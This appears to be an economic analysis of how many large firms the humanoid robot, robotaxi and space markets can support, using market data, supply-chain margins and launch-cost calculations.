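| BYD | 4.27 million | 777 billion yuan ($107 billion) | 40.3 billion yuan | 5% |
| Li Auto | 0.50 million | 144 billion yuan ($20 billion) | 8.0 billion yuan | 6% |
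| Seres | 0.43 million | 145 billion yuan ($20 billion) | 5.9 billion yuan | 4% |
| Leapmotor | 0.29 million | 32 billion yuan ($4 billion) | –2.8 billion yuan | –9% |
| Nio | 0.22 million | 66 billion yuan ($9 billion) | –22.4 billion yuan | –34% |
| Xpeng | 0.19 million | 41 billion yuan ($6 billion) | –5.8 billion yuan | –14% |

BYD would easily pass $10 billion in revenue even without its phone parts. Li Auto and Seres also pass, and older groups such as Geely and Chery, which sell many electric cars too, might as well. Nio had nearly $10 billion in sales but was far from covering its costs. It survived a cash crisis in 2020 because the city of Hefei and other state investors put in 7 billion yuan.

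China's electric-car market is probably the best precedent for a market with many large companies, even though profits are thin. The consultancy AlixPartners counted 129 Chinese electric-car brands in 2024 and expected only 15 to be financially viable by 2030. Even after losing nearly nine-tenths of its brands, the market could pass the ten-company test if the 15 belonged to separate companies and each sold enough.

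The number of firms in an industry, their sales and their profits can therefore vary independently. One firm dominates drones, but its profits are unknown. Electric cars have many makers and very large sales, but even the most successful makers keep only about 5 per cent of sales as profit. Humanoids have more than 150 makers in China alone and sales of about $2 billion a year. One of those makers, Unitree, had excellent margins until recently.

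The car market has room for more companies than the drone market, partly because a car is a large purchase, people want different sizes and styles, and each car contains a lot of expensive material. Full-size humanoids are more like cars in materials and price, though better software could still let one maker pull ahead, as DJI did in drones. Wang Han, an investor quoted by 张, expects robotics companies to go through the same kind of elimination rounds as electric car makers.

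### How national rules could split the market

Trade and security rules can sustain makers that would lose in an open market. The most direct example is the US restriction on new foreign-made humanoids and four-legged robots, introduced in July 2026. The US Commerce Department also began investigating in September 2025 whether imported robots and industrial machinery threaten national security, which could lead to tariffs.

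These measures matter a great deal to Chinese makers. Unitree earned 44 per cent of its main revenue abroad in 2025, and AgiBot wants more than 30 per cent of its 2026 sales to come from overseas. But both can still sell in much of Europe, Asia and the Middle East, so the rules would do more to separate the American market from the rest than to divide the world in half.

China has mostly supported its own makers without shutting foreign ones out. In June 2026 several ministries began a programme to train humanoids in real workplaces, and the state export insurer issued a policy to cover AgiBot's overseas sales. New customs codes also simplify exports of some robots. But China can also restrict supplies to foreign makers. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for some rare-earth magnets, which robot motors use, and Musk said this had affected Optimus. Unitree, a Chinese maker,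 also depends on foreign supplies, and imported materials make up about a fifth of its purchases.

Splitting a market raises the number of makers but can reduce the number of large ones. Suppose buyers worldwide spend $100 billion a year on humanoids and each maker has fixed costs of $1 billion. Under the square-root formula, an open market supports ten firms with sales of $10 billion each. If a barrier protects $30 billion of that spending, the protected market supports five firms with sales of $6 billion each, and the rest of the world supports eight with $8.75 billion each. That makes 13 firms, but none of them is large. With fixed costs of $4 billion, the open market supports five firms and the split market supports six, and all six are large. Protection therefore helps create large companies mainly when high fixed costs would otherwise leave very few.

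Most of the extra cost falls on the smaller market. If its makers account for a tenth of world production, learn only from factories in that market and have a 20 per cent learning rate, their robots cost 2.1 times as much as they would if all makers shared the same experience. Robots in the larger market cost only about 3 per cent more. Irwin and Klenow found that chip makers learned as much from foreign firms as from domestic ones, and with that much sharing, robots in the smaller market would cost about 34 per cent more. American makers that buy Chinese parts could get some of this benefit, unless the rules are extended to parts.

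A penalty of either size would shrink the market that the rules protect. In the robot-arm example, doubling the price of the system raised the cost of its work from $17.30 to $29.30 per worker-hour, just under the $30 that a person costs. Few employers would automate a job to save 70 cents an hour. Some buyers, such as the armed forces, care more about security than price, and they may keep protected makers in business. Skydio, a leading American drone maker, stopped selling to consumers in 2023 and now concentrates on businesses and governments.

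## Finding who keeps the profit

A robot maker can survive a shakeout and still lose most of the profit to its chip supplier or to whoever rents out its robots. Profit goes mainly to firms that supply something buyers need and few others can provide. Every robot needs bolts, but so many firms make them that none can charge much.

### Following one robot from parts to work

Bank of America expects the parts for a Chinese-made humanoid to cost just under $17,000 in 2030. To split that total among suppliers, suppose the robot's computer costs $3,000, about what Nvidia charged for its top robot module in bulk when it launched in 2025. Suppose also that the maker sells the robot for $30,000, close to today's average, to an operator who pays another $15,000 for installation. The operator sells the robot's work to warehouses for $20 per worker-hour, a third less than the $30 they pay people. If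 the robot runs 4,000 hours a year at half a person's speed, it does 10,000 worker-hours of work in five years.

Gross profit in the table is sales minus direct costs, before research and other overheads.

| Stage | Sales | Direct costs | Gross profit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and software tools | $3,000 | $750 | $2,250 | Nvidia's 2025 price and company-wide margin |
| Motors, gears and other parts | $14,000 | $10,500 | $3,500 | Rest of the parts estimate, 25% margin assumed |
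| Finished robot | $30,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | Parts estimate, plus $3,000 assumed for assembly |
| Installation | $15,000 | $12,000 | $3,000 | Assumed |
| Five years of robot work | $200,000 | $140,000 | $60,000 | Assumed |

The operator's costs are $45,000 for the installed robot, $20,000 for upkeep and energy, and $75,000 for a person to help one hour in every eight.

As with replaced wages, who gets the operator's $60,000 depends on competition. If anyone can buy the robot, most of that money will go to the warehouses as the price of a worker-hour falls towards its cost of $14. If only one company's robot can do the job, its maker could charge nearly $90,000 for it and leave operators with almost nothing. If that robot works only with one supplier's computer, the supplier could take much of the gain by raising the computer's price. Installers are in a weaker position because many local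 engineering firms can usually do the work.

A robot maker can avoid depending on a strong supplier by designing the part itself, but only if it sells enough robots to recover the design cost. If a chip costs $500 million to design and saves $2,000 per robot, it pays for itself after 250,000 robots, nearly 17 times as many as AgiBot had made by June 2026. Smaller makers can instead test a second supplier's part and keep their software compatible with both. Even if they rarely buy from the second supplier, being able to switch limits what the first can charge.

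### What Nvidia sells and how much it could keep

The Wall Street Journal's figure of about $10 billion a year for Nvidia's physical AI business is hard to confirm from the company's accounts. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. The other $8.2 billion covers personal computers and game consoles as well as robots and cars. The Journal's figure equals about $2.5 billion a quarter, so it could fit within that amount. But a year earlier Nvidia put its automotive and robotics sales at about $0.6 billion a quarter, so the figure probably includes some data-centre chips that customers use to train driving and robot models.

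Humanoids account for very little of the $10 billion. Counterpoint expects makers to ship about 50,000 of them in 2026. If each had a $3,000 Nvidia computer, those computers would bring in $150 million, or 1.5 per cent of the total.

Nvidia sells robot makers its Jetson computers, from the entry-level Orin Nano 2 to the high-end Thor. It also gives them free models to download and modify, including GR00T for controlling robots and Cosmos for simulating the physical world. Parekh compares this to CUDA, the software that made developers reluctant to leave Nvidia's graphics chips. A robot maker that builds on these tools can still switch to another chip, but it may have to rewrite and retest a lot of its software.

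Nvidia also doesn't need to guess which maker will win. It supplies Waymo, Tesla and several Chinese robotaxi fleets, and has invested in the humanoid makers Figure and Neura Robotics and in Skild AI, which builds robot models. Huang expects physical AI revenue to grow tenfold within a decade, to about $100 billion a year. To reach that by selling $3,000 computers alone, Nvidia would need to put one in about 33 million machines a year.

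A rough calculation from Goldman Sachs' forecast for 2035 suggests that Nvidia could keep most of the profit. If each of the 6.5 million humanoids in the forecast had a $3,000 Nvidia computer, Nvidia would have $19.5 billion in sales and, at its latest operating margin of 67 per cent, about $13 billion in profit. If robot makers kept 5 per cent of their $138 billion in sales as profit, as BYD did in 2024, they would earn about $7 billion between them. Nvidia would then make nearly twice as much as all the robot makers combined. Several of them could still have more than $10 billion in sales and cover their costs, so the market could support many large companies even if one supplier took most of the profit. The personal computer industry worked much like this for decades, with Intel and Microsoft earning far higher margins than the companies that assembled the machines.

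Nvidia is unlikely to supply every robot, though. Small humanoids already sell for about $3,000, so they need much cheaper computers. Tesla designs the computers in its cars and Optimus, and Xpeng uses its own Turing chips in its humanoid. Qualcomm and the Chinese firm D-Robotics sell robot chips to makers that don't want to design their own. If Nvidia's computers were in only a third of Goldman's 6.5 million robots, its profit from them would fall to about $4 billion, less than the robot makers' combined profit.

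Nvidia's sales also depend on governments. Parekh, citing the Journal, describes China as Nvidia's most eager customer for physical AI. The United States bars Nvidia from selling its most powerful AI chips to China but still allows sales of its robot and car chips. If the US or Chinese government stopped those sales, Chinese companies, which make about 95 per cent of the world's humanoids, would have to use other chips.

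### Gears, screws and magnets

According to VerWey's *Physical AI*, a humanoid typically has 20 to 30 or more powered joints, compared with six or seven motors in an industrial arm and two to four in a wheeled warehouse robot. Suppliers can therefore sell more parts for each humanoid, but each maker wants its own version, so they produce many different parts in small numbers. This keeps their margins low and leaves little to reinvest. VerWey finds that much of the parts business is already a commodity trade, and that slim margins discourage start-ups from competing with established firms.

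Precision gears have been one of the most concentrated parts of the supply chain. Japan's Nabtesco claims about 60 per cent of the world market for the heavy gears in the joints of medium and large industrial robots. Another Japanese company, Harmonic Drive Systems, long led in the lighter gears that many humanoids use. The gross margin of its Chinese rival Leaderdrive fell from more than 50 per cent in 2021 to less than 40 per cent in 2024 as competition in China increased. Leaderdrive's revenue in 2024 was only about 390 million yuan ($54 million).

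Even a much bigger robot market might produce only one large gear company. If each of Goldman's 6.5 million humanoids used 25 precision gears at an assumed $60 each, robot makers would spend about $9.8 billion a year on them. A company that sold all of those gears would still fall just short of the $10 billion threshold unless it also supplied other robots.

VerWey reports that planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a strong push or pull, are among the few humanoid parts that nobody can yet mass-produce. Some force and touch sensors can't be mass-produced yet either. Established European suppliers of roller screws include Rollvis in Switzerland and Ewellix, owned by Germany's Schaeffler. Most screw makers are small or belong to larger groups, so their margins on these screws are rarely public. They may be able to charge high prices while supply is short, but several Chinese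 firms are building capacity, and robot makers can design joints that use ordinary gears instead.

The Chinese company JL Mag, one of the largest producers of rare-earth magnets, kept only about 4 per cent of its revenue of 6.8 billion yuan ($940 million) as profit in 2024. The rule seems to predict higher profits, because China makes roughly nine-tenths of the world's rare-earth magnets and robot motors would be heavier and weaker without them. But many Chinese firms make these magnets and compete on price. The Chinese government, which licenses exports, has the bargaining power that the firms lack and can use it for political ends without raising their profits.

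### Selling work instead of machines

A maker that keeps its robots and sells their work can collect far more revenue from each one. In the example, the maker gets $30,000 once if it sells the robot, or $40,000 a year if it sells the robot's work. To reach $10 billion in annual revenue, a company could sell about 333,000 robots every year or operate a fleet of 250,000. A market that looks too small for ten large robot makers might therefore have room for more large companies if they sold work instead of robots.

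The operator, however, has to pay for the fleet and take the risk that it stands idle. At $45,000 each, including installation, 250,000 robots would cost $11.25 billion before generating any revenue. The operator also has to pay for supervision, which costs more than the robot in the example. Some of the higher revenue therefore covers costs that the customer would otherwise have paid.

### Driverless taxis as a test

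Driverless taxis are the largest business so far that sells a machine's work to the public. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has at least 3,800 cars, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). The other main operators are Tesla and the Chinese companies Pony AI, WeRide and Baidu, which calls its service Apollo Go.

| Operator | Latest fleet | Service area | Paid rides | Revenue, third quarter 2026 | Operating result, same quarter |
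|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | at least 3,800 | 15 US cities | 1.53 million in California in September | less than $372 million | part of a $2.05 billion loss |
| Tesla | about 1,800 registered in Texas | several US cities | – | – | – |
| Baidu | – | 30 cities, some for testing only | – | – | – |
| Pony AI | 2,768 | aiming for 20 cities by the end of 2026 | – | $17.8 million from robotaxis | –$68.7 million, whole company |
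| WeRide | over 1,800 in July | over 60 cities in 13 countries | – | $48 million, whole company | loss |

Waymo's figures are upper limits because Alphabet combines them with those of other ventures (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). The loss was up from $1.43 billion a year earlier. In October, Waymo borrowed $5 billion to keep expanding, which was its first debt financing. The same month, it opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*).

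Herger estimates that Waymo provides about 4 million rides a month, but this looks too high. He starts from 1.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area alone. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing only 1.53 million rides in all of California in September, a record. More than half of Waymo's cars are in California, so if cars elsewhere are equally busy, the national total is about 2.8 million a month. At an assumed $20 per ride, Waymo would bring in about $670 million a year, and it would need roughly 15 times as many rides to reach $10 billion.

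Waymo's costs come partly from cars driving empty. In the third quarter its cars drove 18 per cent more miles in California than in the second, while rides fell by 3 per cent. Nearly 48 per cent of the miles had no passenger. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, but some of the driving may also have been preparation for new areas. Remote staff helped about four times per 100 rides, so supervision may now be a smaller problem than empty cars.

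Tesla has been adding cars quickly. Its Texas registrations reached 1,507 in mid-November, ahead of Waymo's 1,321, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). By the end of the month, Tesla had registered 1,107 two-seat Cybercabs, but riders had spotted only 518 of them, according to Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026). Miles are a better comparison because a registered car may not be carrying passengers. Lambert's *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026) reports that Tesla drove 558,000 miles without a safety monitor in its best week, while Waymo averaged 3.9 million a week in the second quarter. Both figures come from Robotaxi Tracker, a community project that collects mileage from the companies' own reports. Tesla passed 10 million total autonomous miles in early December and planned to start Cybercab rides in Miami on the 10th,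 according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

*百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that Baidu's cars drove about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) autonomously in the third quarter, though that total may include driving with a safety operator on board. In 2025 Baidu said its cars in Wuhan had broken even, meaning each car's fares covered its direct operating costs but not the company's research or other overheads. In late March 2026 many cars there stopped working, and Baidu had to suspend commercial rides across the city. In November it was still testing on Wuhan's roads to prepare for a gradual return, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026).

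Pony AI's individual cars now also cover their own costs in Guangzhou and Shenzhen. But the company had an operating loss of $68.7 million on total revenue of $44.6 million, according to its *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Its robotaxi revenue averaged only about $70 per car per day across its fleet, and some of that came from delivering cars to partners instead of fares. WeRide's revenue grew by 88 per cent, but it is losing money too, according to 红星资本局's *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026).

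None of the companies that publish results makes a profit from driverless taxis, partly because they are spending to expand into new cities. The number of operators today therefore doesn't show how many the market can support.

### Whether cities leave room for several operators

A taxi operator needs a permit, depots, chargers and enough cars to keep waits short in each city, and a large fleet in Wuhan doesn't shorten waits in Shenzhen. Different companies could therefore lead in different cities. A city government may also want a second operator in case the first one fails, as Baidu's service did in Wuhan.

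Austin already has two operators of similar size. Tesla drove 438,000 driverless miles there in one week in October, compared with Waymo's weekly average of 406,000 between April and June. In China, Baidu, Pony AI and WeRide compete for many of the same busy districts. 虎嗅网's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026) notes that city permits, passengers and carmakers' factory capacity are all open to rivals, so entering a city first gives only limited protection.

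The driving software is not local, however, and its cost could still leave only a few large operators. Suppose people spend $100 billion a year on driverless rides, spread evenly over 50 cities. Each operator needs $100 million a year for local facilities and staff in every city it serves, plus $4 billion a year for software and research. Under the square-root formula:

| Arrangement | Operators | Average revenue |
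|---|---|---|
| Every operator develops its own software and serves all 50 cities | 3 | $33 billion |
| Trade rules create two separate markets of 25 cities each | 4 (2 in each) | $25 billion |
| Local operators license software for a fee per mile, with different firms in each city | 200 (4 in each) | $0.5 billion |

None of these arrangements produces ten large operators. Trade barriers add one operator to the total, and the United States has already banned Chinese driving software from new cars, starting with the 2027 model year. Local permits allow far more companies, but only if someone else pays for the software, and then none of the operators is large.

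Pony AI is testing a version of the licensing arrangement abroad. Uber and other partners buy the cars and put them into service, and Pony AI collects a technology fee for as long as the cars run, according to 杨 (2026), in *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%*. The partners have committed to more than 4,000 cars. Uber also offers Waymo rides in Austin and Atlanta and is testing with Baidu in London. If several driving systems prove good enough, Uber can keep more of each fare by making their owners compete. If only one does, its owner can raise the fee or bypass Uber and sell rides through its own app, as Waymo does in most of its cities.

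## Applying the test to space

Space, like driverless taxis, has a clear leader, but SpaceX already earns a profit from its main service. It passes the $10 billion threshold even without its AI business. Whether space has room for several more large companies depends on which of the many published market totals one accepts.

### What the headline totals count

The Space Foundation, an American non-profit that promotes the industry, put the space economy at $686 billion in 2025. That would be enough for 68 large companies, but most of the money has little to do with rockets. The table regroups the figures from the foundation's *The State of the Global Space Economy* (2026).

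| What the money paid for, 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Services that use satellite positioning, such as navigation apps | $280 billion |
| Positioning receivers, dishes and ground stations | $140 billion |
| Satellite television and radio | $73 billion |
| All other commercial space activity | $52 billion |
| Government space budgets | $141 billion |

The two largest commercial categories, positioning services and equipment, depend on satellites, but most of the spending in them is on things on the ground. Positioning services include fleet tracking and location-based advertising. About $104 billion of the equipment total is for devices with positioning receivers, mostly phones and other consumer electronics. The governments that run GPS and similar systems receive none of this money because they provide the signals for free.

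The $52 billion covers most of what people usually mean by the space business, including satellite internet, satellite images and commercial launches. It is about half of the $100 billion minimum for ten large companies. It also includes some money twice, since an internet operator pays for satellites and launches and then recovers the cost from its subscribers.

The Satellite Industry Association, an American trade group, counted a far lower total of $429 billion for the same year, of which the commercial satellite industry earned $303 billion (donmcgee, 2026, *Global Space Economy Reaches 429 Billion Dollars as Commercial Satellite Sector Dominates*). The association also found growth of only 3 per cent (Satellite Markets, *Affordability and Productivity Drive Historic Satellite Industry Growth*), while the Space Foundation found 12 per cent. The two totals differ by $257 billion, slightly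 less than the Space Foundation's figure for positioning services, so the association probably excludes most of those services.

Forecasts have the same problem. The consultancy Analysys Mason expects space revenue to total $1.8 trillion from 2023 to 2033 (Rousseau, 2026, *Satcom operators can turbocharge the space economy through launches, pricing and partnerships*). That is less than three times what the Space Foundation counted in 2025. Satellite communications account for $847 billion of the forecast, or about $77 billion a year, which is enough for at most seven large companies.

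### Where AI comes in

Dividing space into separate markets gives a better idea of how many companies each could support. The last column assumes that companies receive all the money and share it evenly.

| Market | Size, 2025 | What AI does | Large companies, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | $19.2 billion | Very little; conventional control software steers and lands rockets | 1 |
| Satellite internet and phone links | $28.4 billion | Helps manage traffic and avoid collisions | 2 |
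| Earth observation | $4.3 billion | Finds objects and changes in images | 0 |
| Military space | about $65 billion | Helps track missiles and sort sensor data | 6 |
| Data centres in orbit | almost nothing | Is the product, since the satellites run AI models | 0 |

The launch figure is the trade body Eurospace's estimate of the value of all orbital launches, and commercial launches account for only $6.2 billion of it. The military figure combines $50.2 billion of American spending with roughly $15 billion for other countries, calculated from the Space Foundation's figures for their later budgets and growth rates. The military figure includes soldiers' pay and other costs that don't go to contractors. It also includes launches and satellite links bought by the armed forces, so some spending is counted in more than one row.

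Earth observation is the space market where AI matters most to buyers. In 2025, companies sold $772 million of raw data and $3.6 billion of analysis and other services based on it, such as reports on crop health. Space Foundation finds that customers increasingly want such analysis instead of images. But software that analyses a photograph of a field isn't physical AI unless a machine acts on the result. The whole market is also less than half the size of one large company.

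The closest match to physical AI is a satellite that repairs or moves other satellites. Northrop Grumman, an American defence contractor, has built one with robotic arms that attach small engines to ageing satellites. The satellite-servicing industry as a whole had revenue of $304 million in 2025. Commercial Moon missions, which also need machines that can act on their own, brought in about $364 million. Most space revenue therefore depends little on modern AI.

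### SpaceX's revenue and market claims

Starlink still accounts for most of what SpaceX earns from space. In the third quarter of 2026, the connectivity business had revenue of $5.25 billion, up 69 per cent from a year earlier, and an operating profit of $2.37 billion, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). Launches and spacecraft brought in $1.77 billion, up only 6 per cent. The rest of the company's $14.6 billion in revenue came from AI, mostly from renting out computing power.

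SpaceX's total revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $7.8 billion in the second, the latter reported in SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026). Based on quarterly results, the space businesses' nine-month total, without AI, is about $16.1 billion, already more than the $15.5 billion for all of 2025.

SpaceX's launch business lost money in 2025 only because of its spending on Starship development. Before that spending, it made about $2.3 billion. Its existing rockets are therefore profitable, and SpaceX is choosing to put the proceeds into a successor.

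The company's claims about its future markets are much harder to defend. SpaceX estimates its addressable market for connectivity at $1.6 trillion, excluding China and Russia, with $870 billion for broadband and $740 billion for mobile service. Its connectivity revenue in 2025 was about 0.7 per cent of that total. The estimate appears to include households that already have fast cable or fibre, most of which have little reason to buy satellite service. The research firm Novaspace expects direct links between satellites and phones to bring in close to $10 billion by 2033, less than 2 per cent of SpaceX's figure for mobile.

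Starlink is still growing quickly, but Gerut reports that it added 1.6 million consumer subscribers in the third quarter, short of the 2.29 million analysts had expected. Staying ahead will also require much more capital spending on connectivity, which analysts expect to rise from $4.2 billion in 2025 to $22.8 billion in 2028. A rival that matched the 2028 figure would invest more in one year than SpaceX's total revenue in 2025.

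### Half the launches and most of the mass

SpaceX's Falcon 9 made 75 of the world's roughly 153 orbital flights in the first half of 2026, or 49 per cent. In 2025 it made 165 flights out of 324 attempts, or 51 per cent. Yet its share of the mass sent to orbit is above 80 per cent.

The two shares differ because SpaceX flies larger and fuller rockets. It launched about 2,200 tonnes in 2025, an average of 13.4 tonnes per flight. If that was 80 per cent of the world total, everyone else averaged about 3.5 tonnes per flight. Some of those other flights used Rocket Lab's Electron, which carries less than a tonne, and others took government satellites to high orbits, where a rocket can carry much less.

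SpaceX's share is different again when measured by revenue. Its launch and spacecraft revenue in 2025 was equal to about 21 per cent of Eurospace's value for all launches. The figure is this low partly because most Falcon flights carry SpaceX's own Starlink satellites, so no outside customer pays for them. Eurospace's total also includes Chinese and Russian government launches, which have a high estimated value but which SpaceX could never have won. The Satellite Industry Association (SIA) attributes to American companies as a group 63 per cent of launches and 59 per cent of the revenue from commercially purchased launches. Mass to orbit is therefore a poor measure of SpaceX's share of sales, although it is a good measure of what the company can do.

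### Why rockets need to fly often

A reusable rocket saves the cost of a new booster on each flight, but its maker has to pay for recovery ships, repair crews, launch pads and years of development. The maker also has to keep open a factory that builds very few boosters. SpaceX has reflown one booster 34 times. If every booster lasted that long, SpaceX would have needed only about five new ones for its 165 flights in 2025. A company with ten flights a year would need a new booster about every three and a half years.

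The cost of a flight depends on how many flights share the fixed costs:

cost per flight = fixed cost per year ÷ flights per year + extra cost of each flight

Suppose a reusable rocket has fixed costs of $1 billion a year, and each flight adds $15 million for fuel, repairs and a new upper stage. A single-use rocket has fixed costs of $500 million a year, but each flight adds $50 million.

| Flights per year | Reusable rocket | Single-use rocket |
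|---|---|---|
| 5 | $215 million | $150 million |
| 10 | $115 million | $100 million |
| 40 | $40 million | $63 million |
| 165 | $21 million | $53 million |

In this example, reuse saves money only from about 15 flights a year. Few companies can find enough customers to fill that many, but SpaceX did so by becoming its own customer. It launched 3,174 Starlink satellites in 2025, which would take about 120 flights at about 26 satellites each. Other customers accounted for about 40 flights. With those customers alone, each flight in the example would cost $40 million instead of $21 million.

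At a price of $70 million, roughly what SpaceX charges for a Falcon 9, the company would make about $49 million on each flight for an outside customer. A rival flying the same rocket ten times a year would lose $45 million per flight and would need 19 flights a year to break even. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, flew its large New Glenn rocket twice in 2025.

Starlink makes Falcon cheap to fly, and is itself cheap to build because it launches on Falcon. A satellite operator that bought 120 launches at $70 million each would pay $8.4 billion, while 120 additional flights would cost SpaceX $1.8 billion. The weakness is that both businesses depend on Starlink's subscribers, so if subscribers left, the cost of launching everyone else's satellites would rise too.

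Starship could strengthen or undermine SpaceX's position. The company designed the current version to carry 100 tonnes and return to Earth intact, and a photograph in *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) shows that it has deployed at least one working Starlink satellite. But Starship could carry everything SpaceX launched in 2025 in 22 flights, too few to spread the cost of a huge new rocket. SpaceX needs a new kind of cargo to fill it, which helps to explain its interest in putting data centres in orbit.

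Even without Starlink, launch would be a small market. With fixed costs of $1 billion a year, the square-root formula gives it room for four companies with average sales of $4.8 billion, so none would be large.

### Governments that want a second supplier

Few rockets would survive if they competed with Falcon on price alone, but governments are willing to pay for an alternative. In April 2025 the US Space Force divided about $13.5 billion of future launches among three companies (Albon, 2025, *Space Force issues $13.5 billion in contracts to 3 launch firms*). It planned to give 28 missions to SpaceX, 19 to United Launch Alliance (ULA, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin) and seven to Blue Origin.

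Events since then show how hard it is to create a competitor by awarding contracts. SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national security missions in 2025. In February 2026 a side booster on ULA's Vulcan rocket malfunctioned for the second time, although the rocket still reached its target, according to *ULA’s Vulcan Gets USSF Payloads to Orbit Despite Another SRB Anomaly* (2026). SatNews reported in *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding* (2026) that in October the Space Force moved six missions to SpaceX because Vulcan couldn't fly.

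Blue Origin had trouble as well when a New Glenn exploded during a fuelling test in May and wrecked its launch pad. Novelly (2026) reported in *Blue Origin rocket explosion shows ‘fragility’ of national-security launch plans* that efforts to bring in more competitors weren't keeping up with the demand for rockets. The Space Force has since allowed two start-ups, Impulse Space and Relativity Federal, to compete for missions (Novelly, 2026, *Space Force adds two startups to military’s growing list*). By November, after another Vulcan mishap, Novelly was describing a crisis in American launch (2026, *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"*).

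These failures send more work to SpaceX in the short run, but they give the government a stronger reason to pay for a backup. If SpaceX had to ground Falcon for a year, the United States would have few other ways to launch a large military satellite. But the contracts are too small to create large companies. The Space Force planned to order these missions over five years, so the $13.5 billion averages $2.7 billion a year for all three firms combined.

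Military satellites are a bigger opportunity than the rockets that carry them. The US government budgeted $63 billion for national security space in 2026 and has proposed more than $126 billion for 2027, partly for Golden Dome, a planned missile shield that will cost at least $175 billion. The Space Foundation expects worldwide military space spending to pass $150 billion if Congress approves the proposal. If half of that went to contractors, it could support seven large companies at most. Unlike launch customers or internet subscribers, a government can also decide how many suppliers it wants.

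### National programmes and wary customers

China would have its own rocket industry however little Falcon cost. American export rules effectively stop Chinese rockets from launching satellites that contain American parts, so the two countries already have largely separate launch markets. China made 92 launch attempts in 2025. At least seven organisations carried out its 27 commercial launches, an average of fewer than four each. At that rate, each launch of a reusable rocket would be very expensive. In July 2026 China recovered a booster from the first flight of its new Long March 10B, so it may soon cut costs if it flies the rocket often enough.

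Two Chinese satellite internet networks could supply the flights for Chinese rockets, as Starlink did for Falcon. Guowang, run by the state-owned company China SatNet, plans 13,000 satellites, and Shanghai's Thousand Sails plans more than 10,000. But by mid-2026 they had launched fewer than 400 between them, according to the Space Foundation's approximate counts.

European governments also want their own systems. The EU is developing a secure network of about 300 satellites, and Germany plans to spend $41 billion on space by 2030. French President Emmanuel Macron has ruled out depending on another major power or "any space magnate". OECD's *The Space Economy at a Glance 2026* (2026) describes governments as central to creating space markets. In Europe, they may also keep more than one supplier in business, even if each gets too few orders to become large.

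Private operators worry instead about funding Starlink when they buy launches from SpaceX. In 2022 Amazon ordered up to 83 launches for its own network, now called Amazon Leo, from ULA, Blue Origin and Europe's Arianespace, and none from SpaceX. But the suppliers' new rockets arrived late, and Amazon later bought flights on SpaceX's Falcon too. By mid-2026 it had just over 300 satellites in orbit instead of the 1,600 its licence required, and it needed a waiver from the US regulator. OneWeb, another Starlink competitor, turned to SpaceX in 2022 after it lost access to Russian rockets. Operators prefer to avoid a competitor's rocket, but they will use one if their satellites would otherwise be stuck on the ground.

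| Company | Main business | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Origin | Rockets and Moon landers | No published revenue; two New Glenn flights in 2025 |
| Rocket Lab | Small rockets and satellites | About $600 million in revenue in 2025; nine Electron flights in the first half of 2026 |
| Amazon Leo | Satellite internet | Over 300 satellites out of more than 3,000 planned |
| China SatNet | Satellite internet (Guowang) | Over 150 satellites out of 13,000 planned |
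| Shanghai Spacecom | Satellite internet (Thousand Sails) | Over 200 satellites out of more than 10,000 planned |
| LandSpace | Chinese commercial rockets | About 36 million yuan ($5 million) in revenue in the first half of 2025 |

Rocket Lab would have to grow about seventeenfold to become large. Its next rocket, Neutron, should carry 14 tonnes, enough to compete for many of Falcon's customers, but it would also need to fly often.

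### Data centres in orbit

The largest claims about space now concern AI computing. A satellite in the right orbit is in sunlight almost all the time, and SpaceX says solar panels in space can produce more than five times as much energy as panels of the same size on the ground. A data centre in orbit also wouldn't have to wait for a connection to the power grid.

In January 2026 SpaceX filed plans with the US communications regulator for up to a million data-centre satellites. About 14,000 working satellites were in orbit at the end of 2025. The Space Foundation reports that the first of the new satellites could launch in 2027, while SpaceX's June prospectus gives 2028 as the earliest date.

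Google's Project Suncatcher, announced in November 2025, would put its AI chips on groups of satellites flying no more than a few hundred metres apart. One design has 81 satellites in a cluster two kilometres across, with lasers carrying data between them. Google and the satellite company Planet plan to launch two prototypes by early 2027.

Some much smaller systems have already flown. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025 and used it to run a Google language model and train a very small one. In China, ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched the first 12 satellites of a planned computing network in May 2025. These flights show that modern chips can work in orbit, at least for a while, but not that computing there is cheaper than on the ground.

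Google estimates that launch prices would have to fall to about $200 per kilogram before launching and running an orbital data centre could cost roughly as much as the electricity for a similar one on Earth. It thinks prices could fall that far by the mid-2030s. SpaceX's goal for Starship is to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99 per cent from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram, to $185 or less. The first version of Falcon 9 cost about $2,700 per kilogram.

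The table shows where a threshold like this comes from by spreading the launch cost of one kilowatt over five years. SpaceX expects its satellites to provide 100 kilowatts of computing power per tonne, or 10 kilograms per kilowatt. Today's Starlink satellites are closer to 20 kilograms per kilowatt.

| Launch price per kilogram | Yearly cost at 10 kg per kilowatt | Yearly cost at 20 kg per kilowatt |
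|---|---|---|
| $2,700 | $5,400 | $10,800 |
| $1,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| $200 | $400 | $800 |

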